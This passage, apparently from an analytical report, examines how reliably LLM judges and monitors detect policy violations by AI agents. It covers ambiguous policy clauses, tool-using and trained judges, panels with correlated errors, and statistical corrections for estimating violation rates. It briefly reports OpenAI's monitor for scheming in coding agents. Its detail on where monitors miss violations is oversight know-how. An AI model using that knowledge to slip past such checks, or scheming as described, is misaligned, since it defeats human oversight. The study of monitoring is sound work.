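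### Does the composite score add anything?

Weng and colleagues combine their three principles into a Policy Invariance Score:

$$\text{PIS} = 1 - 5\,\bigl(0.4\,\Delta_{\text{flip}} + 0.3\,(1-R) + 0.3\,U\bigr)$$

*R* is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction, and *U* is the share of all flips from rewrites that occur on clear cases under the three equivalent rewrites. Negative values of Δ and negative scores count as zero. Weng and colleagues chose the weights themselves and set the factor of 5 so that the worst result would be near zero.

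Because *R* is almost exactly 1 for every judge, *U* accounts for 87% to 90% of the points lost by GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, and for all of those lost by GPT-5.6 Sol. But *U* includes flips that are only rerun noise, and it depends on the sample. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous runs in this part of the study. If its flips had been spread evenly over these runs and the five rewrites, two-thirds would have been on clear runs, and three-fifths of those would have been under equivalent rewrites, which is 40% of all its flips.

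| Judge | *U* | *U* if flips were spread evenly | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 30% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 40% | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43% | 40% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29% | 45% | 0.03 to 0.41 |

(Gemini has a range because some of its answers were unreadable, and the lower score counts each of those as a flip.)

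GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge, flipped its verdict no more often after equivalent rewrites than on identical reruns. The paper calls it "fragile" because 31% of its flips after those rewrites were on clear cases, but an even spread of flips would have put more than 31% there. Noise on clear cases is still a defect, but the jitter rate already measures it. Part of GPT-5.4-mini's lead comes from its sample, in which only half the runs were clear.

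Under the second policy, GPT-5.4-mini has a higher composite score than Claude Haiku (0.64 against 0.57), even though it had about twelve times as many excess flips. Weng and colleagues tried 2,000 random sets of weights and found the ranking under the first policy fairly stable, but changing the weights can't remove the noise from *U*. The composite therefore adds little. The jitter rate, the excess flips and the strict-to-lenient flips are more useful separately, and the paper reports all three.

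### One rule among many

A judge may also apply the same clause differently depending on the rules around it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 chatbot conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's public specification for its models. The judges applied each rule once by itself and once as part of the full list. Depending on the judge, the violation rate changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and it almost always fell when the judge had the full list. One affected rule requires the model to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, which is close to what operators promise about agents.

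In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues also compared each judge's overall verdict with the one implied by its answers about each rule separately. The two conflicted in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this increase is probably because 57 separate questions give a judge many more chances to raise a false alarm. The study has no correct verdicts to compare with, so the judges may be too lenient with the full list, too strict with single rules, or both. Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced the conflicts for three judges and increased them for two.

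### Clauses with more than one defensible reading

Whether an agent complied often depends on how strict the standard is, although the argument so far has assumed that each run has one right verdict. ASSEBench, one source of Weng and colleagues' runs, has two human labels for each run in its safety section, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. The labels differ on about a tenth of the runs, and those runs have no right verdict until someone chooses a standard.

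*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of indeterminacy, ambiguity and vagueness. An instruction is ambiguous if it leaves out context that the reader needs, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept. A $100 limit with no rule about shipping is ambiguous, while a promise to serve the user is vague. Adding a few words would fix the limit but probably not the promise.

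*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports 15 such gaps in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, and two in its retail policy. The airline policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets every customer change cabin. It doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Another clause offers compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. Three agents consistently took this to mean that the reservation must be changed or cancelled before compensation is offered, but the answer key didn't. All 12 attempts at one task that depended on this clause failed. When every agent reads a clause the same way and the answer key differs, there is at least as much reason to suspect the key as the agents.

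Judges also disagree about what a policy means. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's specification, with moderate agreement (a multi-rater kappa of 0.42). The researchers attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the principles. For example, one response explained how loan-approval algorithms work. Claude Sonnet 4 passed it as educational, but OpenAI's o3 objected that it had no disclaimer about financial advice.

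The choice of judge can change the reported violation rate. In *BMMS* (2026), three judges assessed GPT-4o on the same 40 test cases and flagged violations of its firmest rules in 35%, 22.5% and 42.5% of cases.

### Rewrite, fix a reading, or report the disagreement

Rewriting the clause is the cleanest solution if the operator knows what it was meant to require. Cao recommends this over patching individual test cases. In the next version of the airline benchmark, the clauses about upgrades are unchanged and two tasks are settled separately, with the workaround allowed in one and refused in the other. Adding one sentence to the policy would have covered both tasks and any later ones.

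To find out whether a rewrite helped, an operator can use a measure from Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*. They ask a group of people whether the policy permits each of several difficult cases. If a share *x* says yes, the disagreement on that case is

$$d = 4x(1-x)$$

which runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. Suppose 6 of 10 people say that a $95 chair with $12 shipping is within the limit. Then *d* is 0.96. If the operator adds "including shipping" and one person still says yes, *d* falls to 0.36. The policy's score is the average over all cases, so it depends on which cases and people the operator chooses. Asking a language model to rate the text's ambiguity directly is easier, but this failed on policies that Dong and colleagues had written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were.

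Rewriting a policy can also introduce errors. When *BMMS* restated a developer's specification as separate obligations, it dropped one prohibition's exemption for cases where obeying would enable a more severe harm. A judge given only the shortened rule will report violations for actions that the original allowed.

A second option is to keep the clause's wording and specify how to interpret it. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) took this approach for human labels on τ²-bench runs. Under its guideline, annotators rely only on the policy and the recorded evidence. The guideline also covers awkward endings, such as a failed tool call or a customer who leaves before the agent can act. Under one amendment, annotators judge compliance by the state at the end of the conversation. For a shopping agent, that rule could excuse a payment that the user approved only after it was made, so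 operators should publish such rules with their verdicts.

Writing out how a policy should be read reduces disagreement about the verdict. In *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), three people labeled 75 items drawn from European and US regulations, and 38 were contested. Their most common label differed from the one drafted by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 18 items. In 12 of these, a person thought the regulation didn't apply, while Claude thought it applied and the text had broken it. The people then relabeled 35 of the contested items with the conditions for each regulation written out. Afterwards, a majority disagreed with Claude on only nine of the 75. But Claude had used those same conditions from the start, so the greater agreement shows only that the people and Claude now shared a reading, which could still be legally wrong.

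If several readings remain reasonable, the third option is to report that. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how such cases distort comparisons between LLM judges and human raters. Raters normally must pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting them select every answer they consider reasonable, including both verdicts if they could defend either.

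Suppose 20 of 100 runs are borderline, so either verdict is reasonable, but people who have to choose usually say "no violation". Judge A is right on all 80 clear runs but labels the borderline ones "violation", so it agrees with people 80% of the time. Judge B gets 15 clear runs wrong but labels the borderline ones "no violation", so it agrees 85% of the time. The usual method, which compares judges by how often they agree with people, picks judge B, although judge A never gave an unreasonable verdict. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual method could pick a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method chose.

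Under this approach, a compliance report would separately count the runs whose verdict depends on how the policy is read. An operator might report 900 compliant runs, 20 violations and 80 disputed runs. A single rate would be more convenient, but it wouldn't show how the operator had decided to treat the 80 disputed runs.

### Who may settle a reading

Someone needs the authority to settle what a policy means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how US law divides this work. Legislatures write statutes, agencies turn vague ones into detailed regulations, and courts apply them to cases. Precedent limits what a court can decide, higher courts review lower courts' interpretations, and judges can strike down a criminal statute too vague to guide anyone. Legal ambiguity can be useful because these institutions can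 resolve it later. He and colleagues argue that the methods used to train AI models on written principles have no comparable safeguards.

One tested substitute is to tell judge models how to interpret a rule, using either a narrow strategy that keeps to the literal text or a broad one that considers the rule's purpose. For example, two $60 orders on the same afternoon might respect a $100 limit under the narrow strategy but break it under the broad one. Without such instructions, five models split on more than half of the scenarios for 20 of 56 rules. Naming a strategy generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, but the size of the reduction depended on the rule and the strategy.

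A prompt can make judges more consistent, but it can't settle who may choose between the narrow and the broad reading. An operator that chooses after seeing the logs can pick the reading under which it committed no breach. It would be safer to have an outside party approve the readings before the runs, and to record any later ruling with its date and reasons. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* comes fairly close to such a record by publishing each version of its guideline, both annotators' original labels and a written justification for every disputed case.

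## Do stronger or better-equipped judges close the gap?

Some problems with LLM judges may disappear as models improve. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, hardly changed its verdicts when researchers reworded the policy. Developers can also give a judge tools, calculate finer scores from its probabilities, train a small model to find violations, or let several judges vote. Nearly all of these changes help, but most of the tests measure whether an agent completed its task. An agent can do that and still break the policy, for example by buying the right chair without asking first.

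### Completing the task and following the rules

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had the same judges answer both kinds of question about 292 web-agent runs. The judges were 14 decision models, which read a text and answer fixed questions (yes or no, multiple choice, or a rating) with a probability for each answer and no written reasoning. They separated successful runs from failed ones with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.92. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more expensive judge that reasons before it answers, scored 0.93.

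The decision models were far worse at detecting an agent's side effects, which are closer to what a policy forbids, than at judging task success. Their F1 scores on task success were 0.61 to 0.75. On side effects, the best model, Jev, scored 0.35, and Kev-4B flagged no side effects. F1 tends to be lower when positive cases are rare, and side effects are presumably rarer than successes, so part of this difference comes from the data. Still, an operator who picks a judge by its score on task success may get one that misses most side effects.

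### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge with tools can open a file that the agent says it saved, while a judge that only reads the trace has to trust the agent's message. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges with tools on 516 agent runs from 155 tasks. For office software, files and databases, they replayed the recorded actions to rebuild the final state of the system, then let the judge query it. For web research, the judge could search the web to check the agent's answers.

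With tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77 (success is the positive class). The gains were largest where the trace reveals least. The two models gained 31 and 25 points on PowerPoint tasks, where a list of clicks shows little about how a slide looks, and 2 and 6 points on database tasks.

The absolute scores are less impressive. Even with tools, GPT-5-mini scored only 0.68 and 0.67 on the file and database tasks. A program that called every run a success would score about 0.67 on those tasks, because successes and failures were roughly balanced. Only DeepSeek with tools consistently beat the strongest text-only judges, although Shi and colleagues write that their tool-using judges did so in general. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, more than GPT-5-mini with them.

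In compliance checks, tools help judges most with claims about outcomes. A judge with access to the shop's order system can confirm that the agent paid $139, whatever the agent wrote. The order system won't show whether the user agreed first, unless that answer was recorded. The judge can also use these tools only while the environment still exists, and an operator can't replay a real payment.

Another way to equip a judge is to give it the right answer. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write a reference answer for each question in JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one is objectively correct. Eleven of the 14 decision models then reached 90% to 93% accuracy, up from 69% to 85%. The nearest equivalent for a policy is a description of what a violation would look like in the run being judged. GPT-4o agreed closely with experts when it had such descriptions, but people had to write them.

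### Finer scores from the same model

A judge that rates runs from 1 to 5 usually reports only its most probable rating. Suppose it gives run A a 60% chance of deserving a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives run B a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1. It reports a 5 for both. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses the expected score instead:

$$s=\sum_{g=1}^{G} p_g\,g$$

Here *p<sub>g</sub>* is the probability the model assigns to rating *g*. Run A gets 4.6 and run B gets 3.4. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) also averages this score over repeated readings and over separate criteria, such as whether the agent met every requirement and whether the tool outputs contain errors.

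The test compared pairs of runs at the same command-line task, one successful and one failed, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. The ordinary judge gave both runs the same rating in 27% of comparisons, while the expected score never tied. Moving from the coarsest scale to a 20-point one raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Taking sixteen readings instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75% to 76% for any one of them alone.

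These gains are useful for choosing the best of several attempts. On one benchmark, picking among five attempts raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, where a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. The gains are less useful for certification, as one of the paper's examples shows. Two agents had each optimized a database query, but only one had done it correctly. In 100 readings, the ordinary judge tied the two runs 88 times, preferred the correct one 12 times and never preferred the wrong one. The finer score ranked the correct run higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times. The finer score is therefore better for choosing a run, but a tie often reflected the judge's uncertainty more accurately.

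Kwok and colleagues note that averaging repeated readings reduces random error but not bias, so a judge that misreads "ask first" will misread it in all 16 readings. An operator also usually has one run to check against a rule and no second run to compare it with, so the operator still needs a cut-off.

### Models trained to find violations

Wen and colleagues tested rule compliance directly with PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark built from 733 runs of web agents. GPT-4o wrote rules to fit the runs, such as "Do not submit a form without filling mandatory fields", and the researchers matched rules with runs to make about 60,000 pairs, 42% of them violations. People labeled a sample of the pairs, another language model imitated their labels on the rest, and people reviewed the uncertain cases.

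Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.0% to 90.1%. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was about as accurate (90.5%) but took 305 milliseconds per case, compared with 23 for the smaller model. Models trained to detect unsafe content did badly. Three of the four Llama Guard models were right in about 42% of cases because they flagged nearly everything. When Wen and colleagues left one kind of website out of the training data, accuracy was 90.8% on that kind and 93.3% on the others, so the skill seems to transfer.

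The published accuracy and F1 imply that the small model caught about 82% of violations and passed 96% of compliant runs. The 70-billion-parameter model had similar accuracy but caught about 89% of violations and passed 92% of compliant runs. If 2% of runs broke a rule, about 30% of the small model's flags would be correct.

Real policies are probably harder. The runs averaged nine actions, and many of the rules concern named buttons and forms, so code could check them. Most labels came from a model, so part of the 90% figure measures agreement with another judge. Because the pairs were drawn at random from only 733 runs, many runs will also appear in both the training and the test data, although the test on unfamiliar websites largely addresses this problem.

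Jev, the decision model from the company TypeSafe, needs no training on the operator's own violations. Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, compared it with four generative judges, which write out an explanation, on 5,219 agent traces. All five rated risk from 1 to 5, and a 3 or more counted as a violation. The strongest generative judge was GLM-5.2:

| Collection | Traces | Jev: precision, recall | GLM-5.2: precision, recall |
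|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, risks in context | 564 | 93%, 85% | 99%, 88% |
| ATBench500, unsafe behavior | 500 | 89%, 99% | 97%, 77% |
| TraceSafe, altered tool use | 540 | 72%, 64% | 92%, 60% |
| MCPHunt, data crossing between services | 3,615 | 55%, 69% | 80%, 31% |

Jev had a higher average F1 than GLM-5.2 (0.78 against 0.74), took about one second per trace rather than 33, and cost about 1/76 as much. But MCPHunt, which tracks whether credentials and other data end up where they shouldn't, is the closest match to the promise never to share credentials. On MCPHunt, Jev missed 31% of the violations and GLM-5.2 missed 69%. A lower cut-off for flagging violations might have helped GLM-5.2, since its flags were usually right.

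The study also shows that ignoring missing verdicts can make a judge look more reliable than it is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right in 98.7% of its verdicts on ATBench500, but it returned a usable verdict for only 151 of the 500 traces.

A cheap judge can also handle the easy cases and pass the rest to an expensive one. In Subramanian's tests on pairs of chatbot answers, one decision model sent its least confident 17% of cases to Claude Opus 5.5, and the combination matched the accuracy of Opus alone (91.7%). On JudgeBench, another decision model had to send 60% and still fell about two points short. This approach saves a lot of money, but it works only to the extent that the cheap judge's confidence scores identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

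### The newest models on long runs

Longer traces are generally harder to judge. In Wang and Gao's study, Jev's F1 was 0.85 on traces with five to eight steps and 0.58 on those with more than 16, while GLM-5.2's fell from 0.79 to 0.51. (Many of the longest traces came from MCPHunt, the hardest collection, so length isn't the only cause.)

The best result on long runs comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*. They divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as opening a certain file, that the agent had to complete in order. People labeled every step of the agents' runs, spending 5 to 20 hours on each task. Judges from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family then received a whole run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, and answered the same questions. The scores below average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no":

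| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Did the step make progress? | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Is the subgoal possible at all? | 0.62 | 0.92 |

GPT-5.6 Sol judged subgoal completion correctly in 94.1% of cases, close to the second human's 95.6%. Judging all the tasks cost about $250. This accuracy is the strongest evidence that a current model can follow a long run when it has a list of specific things to look for.

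More reasoning didn't improve the weakest answer, which was whether a case was impossible. People marked 15.3% of cases as impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% without reasoning and 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Wang and colleagues suspect that this question is more subjective. Another possible reason is that the judge has to rule out every way the task could be done, including through a menu option hidden in some submenu. If so, such a judge would be better at finding a user's approval in a log than at confirming that the agent never shared a password, but the study tested neither.

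Newer models did worse than an older one on an open-ended question. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, asked judges to read a coding agent's run and name its first mistake, or answer that there was none. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each found a mistake in 46 of 47 failed runs, but also in 8 of 10 successful ones. The older GPT-5.5 flagged 4 of the 10 successful runs, and a human engineer flagged one. Some of these flags may be fair, since an agent can make a real mistake and recover from it, and ten runs is a small sample. But an operator that switches to a newer judge could see its violation count double even though the agent hasn't changed.

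The judges' explanations were also unreliable. Shen and colleagues restarted the agent many times from different points in each failed run to measure its chance of success. At two-thirds of the steps the judges named as the first mistake, that chance didn't fall.

### When the judge sees a shortened trace

A log may be too long to fit in one request, or too expensive to judge in full, so many systems shorten it first by merging several operations into one line, showing only the result that a sub-agent returned, or cutting the early history. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested all three methods in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, using seven judge models on agent runs from four benchmarks. They took the verdicts that were correct on the full trace and gave the same judge a shortened version of the run. Judges lost 31% of their correct verdicts when operations were merged or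 a sub-agent's steps were hidden, and 20% when the early history was cut.

A judge can lose a correct verdict by giving a wrong answer or by refusing to decide. With merged operations, judges that answered directly lost 16% of their correct verdicts, nearly all to wrong answers. Judges that first had to decide whether the visible evidence was sufficient lost 35%, with 11% becoming wrong answers and 24% becoming refusals. Refusing is the correct response if the shortened trace leaves out the payment. The more careful judges therefore lost more correct verdicts overall but would be safer to use, because they gave fewer wrong answers.

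Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test, Sheshanarayana and Goli compared partial repairs. Adding back the names and order of the tool calls, without their arguments or results, recovered 34% to 54%, while restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. But asking the judge again with the same shortened trace recovered 23% to 33%, so some of the losses probably came from unstable verdicts.

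Direct judges were also weak on ATBench, which concerns unsafe behavior and is one of the benchmarks closest to a compliance check. Even with the full trace, their balanced accuracy was only about 55% to 62%, where guessing gives 50%, so it matters little whether their verdicts hold up when the trace is shortened.

An operator with very long logs should therefore keep the originals, test the judge on traces shortened the same way as the real ones, and allow "undecided" as a verdict. Letting the judge request the hidden steps helps only partly. Judges that could do so still lost 18% to 25% of their correct verdicts, perhaps because they didn't always request the steps they needed.

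### Panels of judges

If one judge is right 90% of the time, three judges with a majority vote may do better. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=0.729+0.243=0.972$$

If the three judges always err on the same cases, the majority is right 90% of the time and the two extra judges add nothing. To model partial overlap, suppose the judges give a shared answer in a fraction *r* of cases and err independently in the rest. The correlation between their errors is then *r*, and the majority's accuracy is 97.2% minus 7.2*r* percentage points. With a correlation of 0.56, the majority is right 93.2% of the time.

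Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. To express such a correlation as a number of independent judges, they use

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. However many judges join, the result can't exceed 1/*ρ*.

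| Panel, on the same 400 pairs | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent judges it is worth | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

A majority vote of three judges with 92% accuracy would be right 98.2% of the time if their errors were independent, but this panel reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about safety, the same three models averaged 71% and their majority vote got 68%. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. On the first dataset, errors were about as correlated among frontier models from different companies (0.42 on average) as among Gemini models (0.40). Errors were barely correlated between frontier and small models (0.07),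 and adding the five small models to the six frontier ones raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the best three alone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same with nine older models from seven families, judging whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. It was right in 72.0% of cases, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%, and would have reached about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and those people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Even so, when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11, so an operator shouldn't treat a unanimous panel as proof.

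Adding a second judge helps least when it is another version of the same model. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave exactly the same answer about the first mistake in 52 of 57 runs.

A compliance panel can fail a run on a single flag instead of a majority vote. Three independent judges that each miss 10% of violations would then together miss only 0.1%, but if each also wrongly flags 10% of compliant runs, the panel would wrongly flag 27% of them. Shared errors reduce the benefit here too. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports tests on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of these actions together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. One of the judges and a set of coded rules together missed 1.3%, about what independent errors would give.

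## What do many judge verdicts prove about a whole deployment?

An operator that runs a judge on every log soon has thousands of verdicts and wants to draw a conclusion about the whole deployment. Health officials have the same problem when they screen a population with an imperfect medical test, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. In 100,000 runs, the expected counts are:

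| | Real violation | Compliant run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 900 | 9,900 | 10,800 |
| Judge passes it | 100 | 89,100 | 89,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,800 flags (8.3%) are correct, so a reviewer will open eleven false alarms for each real violation. A pass is much more reliable, since only 100 of the 89,200 passed runs (0.11%) contain a violation. But that is mostly because 99% of all runs comply in the first place.

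### Three claims that need different evidence

"This run complied", "fewer than 1% of runs broke the rule" and "no run broke the rule" are easy to confuse in a compliance report.

For a single passed run, the table gives a 99.89% chance of compliance. This is an average over all passed runs and can be badly wrong for a particular kind of run. Suppose all 1,000 violations happen in the 5,000 runs where the agent fills in a login form. The judge would pass 3,700 of those runs, and 100 of the passed runs (2.7%) would contain a violation. An operator vouching for one of these passed runs should put its chance of compliance at 97.3%.

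The claim that no run broke the rule is far harder to support. A batch of 1,000 passed runs contains 1.1 violations on average, and the chance that all 1,000 are clean is

$$(1-0.00112)^{1000}\approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. For 10,000 passed runs, it is about one in 74,000. To raise the chance to 95% for just 1,000 passed runs, the judge would need a sensitivity of about 99.5%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that large-scale use can turn unlikely events into eventual certainties. (The calculation treats runs as independent. If one malicious product page causes most of the violations, they will come in clusters, so more batches will be clean and the bad ones will be worse.)

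A claim about the violation rate is the most realistic of the three, because an operator can support it without checking every run. But the judge's raw flag rate doesn't support such a claim, because in the table the judge flags 10.8% of runs when 1% of runs actually violate the policy.

### Correcting the flag rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening in 1978, and researchers now apply it to LLM judges. Let *θ* be the true violation rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Flags come from violations that the judge catches and from compliant runs that it wrongly flags, so the flag rate *p* is

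$$p = Se\,\theta + (1-Sp)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\theta=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

For the judge in the table, this is (0.108 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, which is 1%, as it should be.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the coffee-ordering agent, use the formula to show how many faults a weak judge could miss. If a judge flags 10% of conversations and catches only 20% of the faulty ones, the true fault rate is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%, provided it never raises a false alarm. With a specificity of 0.95, the rate is 0.05 / 0.15, or 33%. With a specificity of 0.90, it is zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. They offer these figures only as a rough illustration, because they hadn't measured the specificity and their sensitivity of about 20% is a share of recurring fault patterns, not of conversations.

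The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other numbers. The flight-booking judge that flagged three cases in four had a J of only 0.17. We would expect the judge's flag rate to rise only from 73.5% to 76.8% if the true violation rate rose from 1% to 20%.

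When violations are rare, a small error in the specificity can also make the estimate badly wrong. With the same 10.8% flag rate, a specificity of 91% instead of 90% would imply a violation rate of 2.2%, and a specificity of 89% would imply a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that compares reviews of scientific papers, and sets negative results to zero. The model had a specificity of 91 out of 94, so any flag rate below 3.2% becomes an estimate of zero. But 94 labeled examples are consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. An operator who reported such a zero as "no violations" would hide that uncertainty.

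### A judge that flags nothing

The correction doesn't work for Zhang and colleagues' quality gate, which caught none of the 23 defects that reviewers confirmed. With a flag rate of zero and perfect specificity, the formula gives a defect rate of zero for any sensitivity above zero, and 0/0 if the sensitivity is also zero. Because the gate didn't use the judge's findings, it would have passed the batch whether none of the conversations had such defects or all of them did.

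Zhang and colleagues conclude that when the gate flags no violations, this puts no limit on the true violation rate unless someone collects independent human data. That is right if the judge's sensitivity may be zero, but if it is known to be above zero, the absence of flags does limit the violation rate. For example, if a judge catches 20% of violations and flags none of 1,000 random runs, its long-run flag rate is probably below 0.3%, so the violation rate is probably below 1.5%. Estimating the 20% still requires runs that people have labeled.

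SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI ran a monitor on its own coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of internal runs. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, meant for misbehavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests. OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others.

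That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. If the monitor and the staff tend to miss the same things, the monitor can catch every reported case and still miss most of the real ones. Scheming is presumably hard for both to detect, so it is difficult to estimate a rate from the zero at the highest level.

### What a random sample adds

The simplest way to bound the violation rate is to have people check a random sample of runs. If the true rate is *θ*, the chance of finding no violation in *n* random runs is

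$$(1-\theta)^n$$

For a rate of 1% and 300 runs, this is 4.9%. If people find no violations in 300 random runs, the operator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is about 3/*n*:

| Random runs checked, all clean | Upper limit on the rate | Violations that limit allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
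| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

One violation among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limit assumes that the reviewers are always right, but one annotator of the ordering agent caught only 53% of the violations that the other marked. If the reviewers catch only that share of violations, 300 clean runs give a limit of about 1.9%.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared a model before and after further training. A sample of 2,000 outputs per model typically contained no failures, which showed that both failure rates were below about 0.15% but not whether the training had made failures rarer. A much larger sample showed that it had. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires ten times as many labels to measure it with the same relative precision.

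Sampling can't establish that no run broke the rule. If exactly one of a million runs did, reviewers would have to check 950,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. A judge can reduce the work somewhat, because an operator that reviews every flagged run can draw the random sample from the passed runs alone. The limit then applies to those passed runs.

### Combining verdicts with human labels

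Statisticians have tried to get more from a small human-labeled sample by combining it with the judge's verdicts on the other runs. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. One is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which adjusts the judge's flag rate using its sensitivity and specificity, both estimated from the labeled sample. Another, prediction-powered inference (PPI), measures the difference between the judge's flag rate and the true rate in the labeled sample, then subtracts it from the judge's flag rate on the other runs.

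Suppose people label 1,000 random runs and find violations in 0.9%, while the judge flags 10.6% of the same runs. The judge overstates the rate by 9.7 points. If it flags 10.8% of the remaining runs, PPI estimates a violation rate of 1.1%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human figure and adjusts it only as far as the judge deserves:

$$\hat\theta = 0.9\% + \lambda\,(10.8\%-10.6\%)$$

With *λ* = 1, this is ordinary PPI. If the violation rate is 1% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and specificity, the best *λ* is about 0.08. The estimate is then 0.92%, and the judge's verdicts hardly affect it.

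Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen and that no standard method beats PPI++ for yes-or-no verdicts. They also tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the choices as the labeled sample. The PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true value about as often as intended. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which covers most of the possible range. In some tests, intervals from the raw verdicts never contained the true value.

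The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to ignore the judge and use the human labels alone. Each labeled sample had only 41 to 49 choices, and an ordinary interval from that many human labels would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing here.

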